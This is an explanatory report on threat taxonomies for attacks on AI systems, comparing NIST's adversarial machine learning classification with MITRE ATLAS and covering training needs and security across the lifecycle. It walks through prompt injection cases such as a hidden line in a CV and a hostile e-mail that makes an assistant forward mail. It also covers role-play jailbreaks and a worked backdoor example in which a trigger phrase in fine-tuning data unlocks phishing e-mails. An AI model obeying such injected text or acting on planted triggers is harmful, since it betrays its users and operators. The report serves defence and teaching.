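# Teaching teams to recognise attacks on AI systems: shared threat taxonomies, training and security across the lifecycle

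## Attacks on AI systems and the people who need to recognise them

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Some of the earliest work, in 2006 and 2008, dealt with attacks on software that detects computer worms and spam. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on AML posted between 2021 and July 2024. Most of the people who build, guard and pay for AI systems will never read those papers, but their everyday decisions affect how vulnerable a system is to attack. A fairly short list of attacks covers most of what they need to know.

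### From training data to tools

Developers train a model by running examples through it and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs come close to the right ones. A predictive model learns to sort or score things, such as telling spam from ordinary mail, while a generative model produces text or images. Large language models, the generative models behind chatbots, first learn general patterns from huge amounts of internet text. Developers then fine-tune them on smaller sets of written examples and human ratings to make their answers more useful and less harmful.

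At deployment, the developer makes the model available to users and places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. Many organisations then connect the model to documents and tools. Software may fetch documents relevant to the user's question and add them to the model's input. In an AI agent, the model plans and acts through tools such as e-mail, files or code, and the result of each action is added to the input for the next step. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build the product, so few people see the whole process.

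### The main attacks

In an **evasion** attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model misjudges it. The standard example is a stop sign altered just enough that a vision system mistakes it for a speed limit sign.

**Poisoning** corrupts training data or the model itself. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of e-mails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious mail would get through. Vassilev (2025) reports in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* that some attacks corrupt only about 0.001% of the data, or one item in 100,000.

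A **backdoor** is a poisoning effect that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have planted one in a face recognition system, using a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. Without the trigger the system works normally, so a routine accuracy test is likely to miss the backdoor.

A **privacy attack** uses a model's outputs to learn about its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease. An outsider who establishes that someone's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis without opening the record. This is possible because a model usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, and its outputs can reveal the difference.

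**Model extraction** means copying a model or its parameters by querying it. For example, a customer of a paid online service could send it thousands of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers cannot make an exact copy but can build a model that performs about as well. Attackers often use the copy to rehearse other attacks in private.

**Prompt injection** is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as when a shopper tells a store's chatbot to forget the store's rules and approve a refund. It is indirect if the text is in other material the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model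 to approve it. The recruiter, who is using the system, is the victim and has typed nothing unusual.

A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. One familiar method is role-play, in which the user asks the model to answer as a character to whom the usual limits would not apply. A jailbreak targets the developer's safety training, while prompt injection targets the instructions of a particular application, though a single message can do both.

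Many faults involve no attacker. Vassilev separates adversarial risk, which comes from deliberate action, from inherent risk, such as errors, implementation flaws and hallucinations (confident false statements). The term *failure mode* covers both. The two can look the same from outside but need different responses. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, it needs correcting whether or not a customer talked it into doing so. If a customer did, somebody should also look for other customers who have tried it.

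### When each attack enters

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides a system's life into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It acknowledges that international frameworks do not divide the lifecycle consistently. Guidelines that the NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued with partner agencies in November 2023 used four phases, with no separate one for end of life. ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, has since adopted the UK's five phases in its own standard. The table below sets the attacks against those five phases.

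| Lifecycle phase | What an attacker can do | Attacks that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Little directly, though choices about data, suppliers and tools settle which attacks will be possible later | None |
| Development | Plant corrupt data in public sources, or offer a tampered model for download | Poisoning, backdoors |
| Deployment | Send inputs, study outputs, leave text where the model will read it | Evasion, privacy attacks, model extraction, prompt injection, jailbreaks |
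| Maintenance | Feed bad examples to a system that keeps learning from its users | Poisoning again, plus everything possible at deployment |
| End of life | Recover data or models that nobody deleted | Mostly ordinary data theft |

Attacks during maintenance tend to get less attention than they deserve. Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within about a day, after users had poisoned it through conversation. Tay, the Gmail filter and a malware classification service all kept updating themselves on new data, and all were poisoned after release. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute for readers without a background in AI security, includes this route in its model of an AI system, with data flowing from the operation environment back into the training environment. A team that looks for poisoning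 only during development will miss it.

People may also notice an attack in a later phase than the one in which it enters. A backdoor can stay inactive from development until its trigger appears in use. The UK government warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore asks them to record the source of each piece of public training data and when they obtained it, so that they can check a later report of poisoning against their own data.

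### Why ordinary software security misses them

AI systems run on servers, use passwords and depend on other people's code, so they still need all the usual security work. But some of that work relies on assumptions that do not hold for a trained model.

One assumption is that a system can keep instructions apart from data. SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old, works when a site fails to do this. The attacker types a database command into a web form, and the site runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the system prompt, the user's question and a fetched web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token.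 David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. Developers can make attacks harder by marking off the untrusted text or training the model to give priority to its proper instructions. Blocking known bad phrases helps much less, because there are endless ways to reword them.

Language models also violate an assumption of ordinary testing, that a program which handled an input correctly once will do so again. They are probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs, and an attack that fails fifty times in testing may work on the fifty-first. An opinion article in the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine argues that security teams can therefore give only statistical assurances about such systems, with a wide margin of uncertainty. Vassilev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. The widely used machine-learning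 algorithms lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that parts of modern cryptography have, and developers adopt most defences because they seem to work.

Models are also hard to inspect. A conventional scanner looks through code for known faults, but what a model has learned is stored in billions of numbers, called weights, and reading them doesn't show how the model will behave. Vassilev calls scanning them meaningless but, in the same presentation, advises developers to scan any model they download. Scanning is still useful because several common file formats for storing weights can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the model, and a scanner may catch that code. A clean scan is no evidence that the model itself is free of backdoors, though a manager who sees only the word "clean" on a report could easily assume that it is.

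### Threat, vulnerability, attack and risk

Security work gives distinct meanings to threat, vulnerability, attack and risk, which everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. For example, a firm's staff might use an assistant that reads incoming e-mail and can forward messages. A *threat* is a possible cause of harm, in this case an outsider who wants the firm's correspondence. A *vulnerability* is a weakness the threat could use, which here is that the assistant may act on instructions it finds in a stranger's e-mail. An *attack* is an actual attempt, such as a message with a hidden request to forward certain mail to an outside address. The *risk* is the likelihood and size of the loss.

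Now suppose the firm removes the assistant's ability to forward mail. The outsider is still interested, the model is just as easy to confuse, and hostile messages may keep arriving, but the risk is much lower. David C recommends roughly this strategy for prompt injection: accept that the model is "inherently confusable" and use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do when somebody confuses it. A team without separate words for vulnerability and risk would have trouble stating that plan.

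### Who decides what

Developers choose the data sources, the models they build on and the permissions each tool receives. The UK government asks them to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risk of each. An attacker who can steer the model can, at worst, do anything they could do with direct access to its tools. David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party, so an assistant reading mail from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger has.

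Security staff test the system, monitor it in use and respond when something goes wrong. The British code calls for testers with skills relevant to AI, logs of what users and the system do, and an incident plan that has been tested. Some of the signs to look for in those logs are new. For example, an attacker will usually need several attempts to make a prompt injection work, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of one. Someone who had never heard of the attack would probably think a bug had caused the failures.

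Risk analysts and managers decide whether to accept the risk that remains, how much to spend on reducing it, and how to meet the organisation's legal duties, such as data protection law where the training data is personal. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any acceptable level of risk because it depends too much on the organisation and the use. The UK government bases the choice of controls on their cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk, and warns that AI systems will carry higher risk even with controls in place.

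This division into three groups is a simplification. The British code assigns duties to kinds of organisation, not job titles, and in a small company one person may do all of this work. Where the groups are separate, each tends to lack knowledge that another has. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* therefore addresses security practitioners and AI developers together. It explains to security staff how data, infrastructure and applications fit together with models, and to developers how their choices affect security. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* add that formal data science courses do not always cover security.

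Confusion between prompt injection and SQL injection shows how security engineers, managers and developers can misunderstand each other even when they all use the correct term. David C reports that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two attacks are conceptually the same. Vassilev and colleagues also describe the underlying flaws as similar, and they are right about the cause, since both attacks pass off data as instructions, but the remedies differ. A security engineer might tell a manager that the e-mail assistant has an injection flaw, thinking of the kind that a patch closes. If the firm then buys a filter and the manager records the flaw as fixed, the developer may leave the assistant's forwarding permission switched on.

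### Adversarial literacy

*Adversarial literacy* is the ability to recognise an attack on an AI system, name it and take the step one's job requires. Few sources use the phrase. The closest wording is in NCSC and CISA's 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The agencies expect senior leaders to understand the threats and their mitigations. They expect data scientists and developers to stay aware of threats and failure modes and "help risk owners to make informed decisions".

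The last part of the definition, the step one's job requires, means that literacy differs by role. A developer, a security analyst and a manager can all respond to the doctored CV without knowing how to write the attack. The developer might strip hidden text from uploads and stop the model from approving anyone without a human decision. The analyst would keep the logs and search for other CVs with the same trick. The manager has to decide whether to keep the tool in service meanwhile and whether to review the candidates it has already scored.

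Organisations use several kinds of document to teach this, and they differ in what a reader can learn from them. A *glossary* defines terms, usually in alphabetical order. The one at the end of the British code has separate entries for "inference attack" and "model inversion". Both describe a privacy attack that extracts sensitive information from a model's outputs, but neither explains how the two terms relate. A *threat taxonomy* classifies the ways an AI system can be attacked or fail and defines each class, so it has to show how such terms relate. NIST's report contains both a taxonomy, organised by type of system and attacker's aim, and a glossary. A *checklist* lists things to do or verify. Someone who understands very little of it can still complete it, which is both a strength and a weakness. The NCSC states that its principles are not a checklist.

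Most of this material is based on the claims that a common vocabulary and training help teams protect AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues aim to establish "a common language" on which later standards can build, and Vassilev expects the index of attacks to help universities design courses. The UK government wants staff to receive AI security training tailored to their roles, and David C calls developers' awareness of prompt injection a key first step.

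These are recommendations from experienced people, not measured results. If the claim about vocabulary is true, people who share a taxonomy should use the same name for an event more often than people who do not, and should find more of the weaknesses in a design during threat modelling (a structured review of what could go wrong). If the claim about training is true, trained staff should catch attacks that untrained staff miss, and still do so some months after the course. Neither result would show that systems are safer, because a team can name an attack correctly and still leave on the permission that allows it.

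## A classification drawn from research papers: the NIST taxonomy

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* report is an obvious candidate for testing whether a shared vocabulary helps, since NIST intended it as a common language and gave the attacks numbers as well as names. The report draws mainly on published research, which makes its definitions precise but also causes its main weakness.

### Five properties of an attack

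Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of learning at which it happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The system is either predictive or generative, and each type has its own set of classes. The stage is either training or deployment, a coarser division than the five phases of the British code. An attack on a spam filter that keeps learning after release counts as a training attack, even though the filter is in service.

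Three of the goals come from ordinary computer security. An availability attack denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity attack makes the system produce the output the attacker wants instead of the right one. A privacy attack leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs, as in a jailbreak.

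The word "privacy" may confuse security staff, who would normally say "confidentiality". AML researchers tend to use "privacy" for both, so NIST classes model extraction as a privacy attack even when the only secret it reveals is a company's own model.

Capabilities are what an attacker controls. The taxonomy lists four for generative systems: part of the training data, the model's parameters, the documents or web pages that the model will read ("resource control"), and the ability to send queries. It lists six for predictive systems, but one of these, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. Malware detection often works this way, since anyone can submit a file to a sharing service but antivirus software labels it. A poisoning attack that succeeds under this restriction is a "clean-label" attack.

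The taxonomy also groups attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only use it as a customer would. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Keeping a model secret protects it less than its owner might expect. Recent black-box methods can fool an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also practise on a substitute model they know fully before trying the real target.

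### A trigger phrase in a fine-tuning set

Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 sample conversations between customers and staff, some of them from a public website. An attacker contributed 50 of the conversations from that website. In each one, the customer's message contains the odd phrase "seven green umbrellas", and the assistant does something it should refuse to do, such as writing a phishing e-mail. The fine-tuned model still refuses such requests unless the phrase is present. This kind of attack is plausible. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoned human feedback gave a model a trigger that worked as a universal jailbreak.

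| Property | Choices for a generative system | The retailer's model |
|---|---|---|
| System type | Generative (the alternative is predictive) | Generative |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Training, with the effect at deployment |
| Goal | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | Misuse |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, model or resources; query access | Control of some training data, then query access to use the phrase |
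| Knowledge | White-box, gray-box or black-box | Black-box may be enough |

The goal depends on what the attacker taught the model to do. If the phrase made the assistant quote false refund terms, the goal would be to violate integrity. If it made the assistant repeat customers' details from the training conversations, the goal would be to violate privacy. The poisoned data could look much the same in all these cases, so an investigator who has found the 50 conversations still has to read them to learn what the attacker wanted.

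The retailer can work out where to intervene from the capabilities an attack requires. In the literature on predictive systems, backdoors are the only attacks that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. The retailer could interrupt this one by restricting who can contribute conversations, or by noticing strange behaviour in use. Watching for the phrase itself is unlikely to work, because nobody at the retailer knows what it is. If the assistant reads product reviews, the attacker could hide the phrase in a review instead of typing it into the assistant, which would require resource control rather than query access.

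If the attacker had instead offered the retailer a ready-made model with the trigger already inside, the attack would belong to a different class, supply chain attacks by model poisoning. Fine-tuning such a model on clean data may not remove the trigger, as researchers have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

### What the index numbers identify

The 2025 edition opens with an index that gives each attack an identifier. The table below has a selection.

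| Heading | Identifier | Some of the attacks under it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | NISTAML.01 | Data poisoning (.013), energy-latency attacks, which make a model waste time and computing power (.014) |
| Integrity | NISTAML.02 | Evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024) |
| Privacy | NISTAML.03 | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) |
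| Misuse | NISTAML.04 | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain | NISTAML.05 | Model poisoning (.051) |

Precise definitions are most useful in the privacy group, where everyday terms are easily confused. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Property inference reveals something about the data as a whole, such as the share of people in it with a sensitive characteristic. Reconstruction recovers the content of records. Model inversion belongs with reconstruction, although it recovers a typical example of a class rather than an actual record. The British code's glossary does not connect model inversion to "inference attack". A data protection officer would need to know which of these attacks had happened, because learning that 30% of a hospital's patients smoke is a very different breach from learning that a named person is one of the patients.

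The index is less consistent elsewhere. Prompt injection has the number .018 under all four goals, so the number alone does not identify the goal. Model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain, which is a route rather than a goal. The index lists .018 as "prompt injection", but the section with that number covers "direct prompting attacks", of which direct prompt injection is only a subset.

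If the retailer's analyst knows that the attacker's goal is misuse, they will find only prompt injection under that heading, because backdoor poisoning is listed under integrity and privacy. They may then search the chat logs instead of the training data. Even an analyst who suspects poisoning has to choose between two numbers. The report's section on predictive systems defines a backdoor by its trigger, which suggests .023, but its section on generative systems treats a trigger word that spoils a model's summaries as an example of targeted poisoning, which is .024. Two careful analysts could therefore record the same incident under different numbers, and both could cite the report in support.

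Vassilev has presented the index as a basis for products that check compliance automatically. Software that matches numbers can't sort out a misfiled attack the way a person reading the text can. In June 2025, Vassilev and colleagues posted a notice that the first page of the index contains an error, which they plan to correct in a later revision. Teams that use the identifiers would benefit from recording the goal and the edition beside each one.

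### Editions and drafts since 2019

NIST's first draft of the classification (NIST, 2019), released in October of that year, combined earlier surveys and arranged the subject under attacks, defences and consequences. Vassilev and colleagues replaced it with a new draft in March 2023. By the finished edition of January 2024, NIST had adopted the present arrangement by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

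The 2024 edition listed four main types of attack: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported these correctly but swapped the definitions of predictive and generative AI, saying that predictive AI creates new content and generative AI forecasts outcomes from historical data. The error is small, but many people will learn these terms only from summaries like this one.

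The March 2025 edition replaced "abuse" with "misuse" and changed what the category means. According to GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, abuse meant using indirect prompt injection to turn a generative system to the attacker's own ends. Misuse means getting round the owner's restrictions, which a user can do by typing. An attack that makes an assistant leak a customer's data after reading a hostile web page was a fair example of abuse in 2024, but the 2025 edition classes it as a privacy attack. An organisation that only swapped the words in its incident records would therefore have misfiled some of its old cases. The 2025 edition still lists "abuse" among its keywords, although it no longer has a class of that name.

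The 2025 edition also added the index, more on supply chain attacks, a list of benchmarks and a section on agents. The section on agents was less than a page long, though the report explained elsewhere how hostile text could hijack an agent.

The draft of 9 November 2026, which has a new number, SP 2400-102, gives much more space to agents. NIST (2026) says it focuses on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, with a separate index of these attacks beside the general one. This was overdue, since a company that deploys an agent needs words for what can happen at each step. The draft keeps the basic arrangement by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues are accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so the classes may still change. A trainer who needs stable references should cite the March 2025 edition and expect to rewrite the material on agents.

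### From AI to SI

The abstract of the new draft replaces "AI systems" with "SI systems", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The change follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and is unrelated to the taxonomy's content.

Hindustan Times printed the text of Donald Trump's order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their reports, websites, correspondence and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change older documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order gives SI the same scope as the existing statutory definition of AI, and gives the president's science adviser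 60 days to propose a new statutory definition.

So an "SI system" in the NIST draft is simply an AI system. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) defines "SI agents" as systems that can take in information and act autonomously towards a goal, typically a generative model with tools. That definition also doesn't require more than human ability.

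Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses people at every task. Many readers will therefore assume that a report on attacks on agentic SI systems is about the distant future. A manager could reasonably make this mistake even though the report applies to the e-mail assistant the company installed last spring.

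Usage is already mixed. The new draft lists "artificial intelligence" among its keywords, and one of its authors works at the UK AI Security Institute. The UK government has made no such change in its code of practice. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* places a NIST task group in the "NIST AI Consortium", while ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* places the same group in the "NIST SI Consortium". In *AI by any other name*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Dickey writes that the order is a terminology challenge for governance programmes but leaves legal definitions unchanged for now.

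The dispute over terms has a limited effect on the vocabulary of attacks. "Poisoning", "evasion" and "prompt injection" mean what they did before, and "adversarial machine learning" contains neither disputed term. But the dispute makes it harder to find documents and understand their scope. Someone who searches for guidance on AI agents may miss a document about SI agents, and a firm with American and British offices will have to use both terms. A line in the company glossary would solve most of these problems.

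### What NIST says about defences

The taxonomy gives mitigations for each class of attack, but when NIST announced the 2024 edition, it told developers that there was no foolproof defence. According to the 2025 edition, many defences disappoint because researchers test them against weak attacks before publishing them, and somebody then breaks them with stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences using adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want every mitigation tested against strong adaptive attacks. A manager considering a security product could ask whether its testers knew how it worked and were trying to beat it.

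Even the defences that have held up best against evasion have drawbacks. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, but it takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing takes the most likely prediction when random noise is added to the input. It can prove that no alteration below a certain size will change the answer, but only for some inputs. Formal verification can also provide mathematical guarantees, but it scales poorly to large networks.

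The retailer would have a harder time. Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed triggers, such as a small patch in one corner. Some defences try to reconstruct the trigger and others look for training examples that stand out, but subtle poisoning can defeat either approach. Defences also face a theoretical obstacle, because without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. A customer-service model should learn to give certain responses to certain phrases, and the planted phrase looks like another of these.

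The NIST taxonomy sensibly recommends checking data downloaded from the web against cryptographic hashes (short codes that change if the file changes). This protects a developer if somebody buys an expired web address from a dataset's list and replaces the content. It would not help the retailer, whose 50 conversations were hostile from the start. The taxonomy's other advice is much the same as David C's on prompt injection, which is not to trust the model and to limit the harm it can do.

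Differential privacy is a defence against privacy attacks that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds a measured amount of randomness during training or to published statistics. In its basic form, it guarantees that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, where the developer chooses ε. A small ε gives strong privacy but less accurate results. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an outsider can learn almost nothing about whether a person was included. The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, for which the factor is over 300 million, so the bound alone guarantees very little. The real protection may be much stronger because the analysis assumes the worst case, and the NIST taxonomy recommends measuring it with test attacks. Differential privacy also does not prevent model extraction, because it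 protects the training data and not the model.

In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel's incompleteness theorems set limits on what formal systems can prove. NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems rather than securing them once. If that is right, training has to be continuous too, because a course that teaches last year's defences as settled answers will soon mislead people.

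### What researchers study and what attackers do

NIST bases the new draft on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own experts' research. NIST does not mention any trial with the developers, evaluators and managers the draft is meant for. The taxonomy is therefore good evidence of which attacks are possible and how specialists distinguish them, but weak evidence of how often each one happens or whether a busy developer could use the classes correctly.

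The 2025 edition gives the most space to what researchers have studied most. In the chapter on predictive systems, about three pages explain how an attacker with full knowledge of a model can calculate the smallest change that will fool it. Real-world evasion gets roughly a page, and the attacks described there involve little or no calculation. Researchers studying a commercial detector of phishing websites found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man got fake driving licences past the same service by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

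A security analyst who learned about evasion only from the technical pages might look for invisible changes to pixels and overlook a disguise such as a wig. The definition of evasion covers the wig, since it also alters the input. But the examples people learn with probably shape what they notice, and most of the examples in the taxonomy come from laboratories. The chapter on predictive AI has sections on real cases of evasion and poisoning but none on real privacy attacks, although it spends several pages on how to carry them out.

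Oprea and her co-authors have also given different impressions of how hard poisoning is. GovCIO Media reported that Oprea called most of the attacks in the 2024 edition fairly easy to mount and said that poisoning could take only a few dozen training samples. The 2025 edition describes poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Both can be true, because a few dozen samples may be enough but the attacker still has to get them into the right dataset. This is easy if the developer collects data from open websites and hard otherwise. A risk analyst needs to know which case applies to the company's own data, and a general taxonomy cannot provide that information.

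There is still a good case for drawing on research papers, because a catalogue limited to known incidents would always lag behind attackers. Some attacks, such as dormant backdoors, also leave few traces, so a shortage of reported cases is poor evidence that they are rare. Researchers study attackers with complete knowledge of a system to find out how it holds up in the worst case. The literature is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding what to build defences against, but a record of real attacks would be more useful for deciding what to teach first to people who have only an afternoon. NIST takes several of its cases from one such record, MITRE's ATLAS.

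## Catalogues built from observed attacks: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a free public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its list of web security flaws, publishes two shorter lists, one for applications that use language models and one for agents. MITRE and OWASP try to start from observed attacks, whereas NIST started from research papers, but the two approaches overlap because researchers carried out many of the observed attacks.

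### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of the methods attackers use against ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders, based on real-world observations.

Both catalogues divide an attack into steps. A *tactic* is the attacker's aim at one step, such as getting in or taking data out, and a *technique* is a way to achieve it. Some techniques have sub-techniques, and most come with mitigations, which are measures that make the technique harder to use or less harmful. An ATLAS case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques.

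If the e-mail assistant obeys a hidden request to forward the firm's correspondence, NIST's taxonomy would put the whole attack under one goal, privacy, while ATLAS would divide it into at least two steps. The hidden request is "LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect", under the tactic Execution, and the forwarding is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", under the tactic Exfiltration. An analyst can therefore look for the attack in both the incoming mail and the log of what the assistant sent.

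Most ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK, but two are new. AI Model Access covers how an attacker gets to query the model or obtain its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training firm, opens with a case from 2020 that involves both. Microsoft's red team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until they could build a working copy of it (model extraction). They then found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused (evasion).

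CyberDefenders goes on to describe the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but its own opening example was an authorised exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked a Microsoft system. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *MITRE ATLAS*, more accurately describes ATLAS as including "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups alongside observed attacks. Trainees who assume every case was a crime will overestimate how much criminals have done so far.

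The same guide suggests a good exercise in which a team goes through a case study and asks at each step whether they would have noticed it. It reports that most teams find they would miss the steps specific to AI, because nobody logs queries to the model or audits an assistant's tool calls. The guide gives no data for this, but a team can easily check whether it is true of them.

### Three levels of evidence

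Since September 2025, MITRE has used a field called "technique maturity" to record how much evidence there is for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Somebody has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | A red team exercise or demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic system that uses AI |
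| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real-world incident |

This partly separates laboratory results from crime, and visitors to the ATLAS website can now filter techniques by level. A trainer with one afternoon could reasonably start with the realized techniques.

However, the levels record the strongest evidence for a technique, not how much evidence there is. A single real incident is enough to make a technique "realized", so one that criminals use every day gets the same label as one that somebody used once, years ago. A technique may be at the bottom level, "feasible", because nobody has tried it on a real system or because nobody has caught the people who did. Dormant backdoors are an obvious candidate for the second explanation.

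### Growth since 2020

MITRE, Microsoft and other contributors created the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. It was relaunched as ATLAS in June 2021, with 13 case studies and 30 techniques (MITRE, 2021). By September 2025 the catalogue had more than doubled in size, and it has grown quickly since. The data file for the 27 May 2026 release lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). The other figures for that release come from CyberDefenders and EC-Council, a certification body.

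| | June 2021 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | about 70 |
| Mitigations | not given | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 57 |

EC-Council counts 170 techniques, apparently because it includes sub-techniques. On a like-for-like basis, the catalogue has grown by about 50% since September 2025. Comparing the 170 with the 66 techniques listed then would put the growth at more than 150%.

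Even a correct count of ATLAS entries is a poor guide to how fast the threat is growing, because more people are now writing entries. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) started in 2024. Sixteen organisations contributed, including Microsoft, five banks, a hospital company and several security vendors. The project helped to develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so anyone who quotes a count should also give the release.

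Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, has had a particularly large role. MITRE worked with it on the agent techniques in the September 2025 release, and Zenity says it helped shape five more in the first update of 2026. One of these is "AI Agent Clickbait", in which a web page lures an agent into clicking or running something harmful. Zenity's example is a hypothetical purchasing agent. Zenity also contributed a case study on SesameOp, a backdoor whose operators hid their commands in traffic to an OpenAI service.

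Zenity also says that security leaders increasingly ask whether a vendor's product maps its detections to ATLAS. A vendor can therefore help define a technique and then sell a product that detects it. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and vendors see attacks in their customers' systems that academics never will. But vendors have no commercial reason to propose entries for problems their products don't address, and outside researchers have found gaps in ATLAS.

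Zenity also suggests judging an organisation's maturity partly by the percentage of relevant techniques that it has mapped to monitoring controls. A high percentage might mean very little, because one log that catches one crude form of prompt injection would be enough to count that technique as covered. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Sundar (*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, 2026) directs research, has published a case study on ATT&CK that shows how high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in what a team has implemented.

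Names in ATLAS also change, and in September 2025 "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, moved the boundary between the two catalogues by adding prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, as 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. The part of ATT&CK that covers business systems has 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). A conventional security team may now come across prompt injection in ATT&CK without opening ATLAS. This probably helps awareness, but a firm now has to decide which MITRE catalogue its incident records should refer to.

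### Four OpenClaw cases

On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's files, accounts and applications without constant supervision. The investigation covered four cases from between 25 January and 3 February.

In the earliest case, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications, and could take full control of the isolated environment where the agent ran by typing requests into the chat window.

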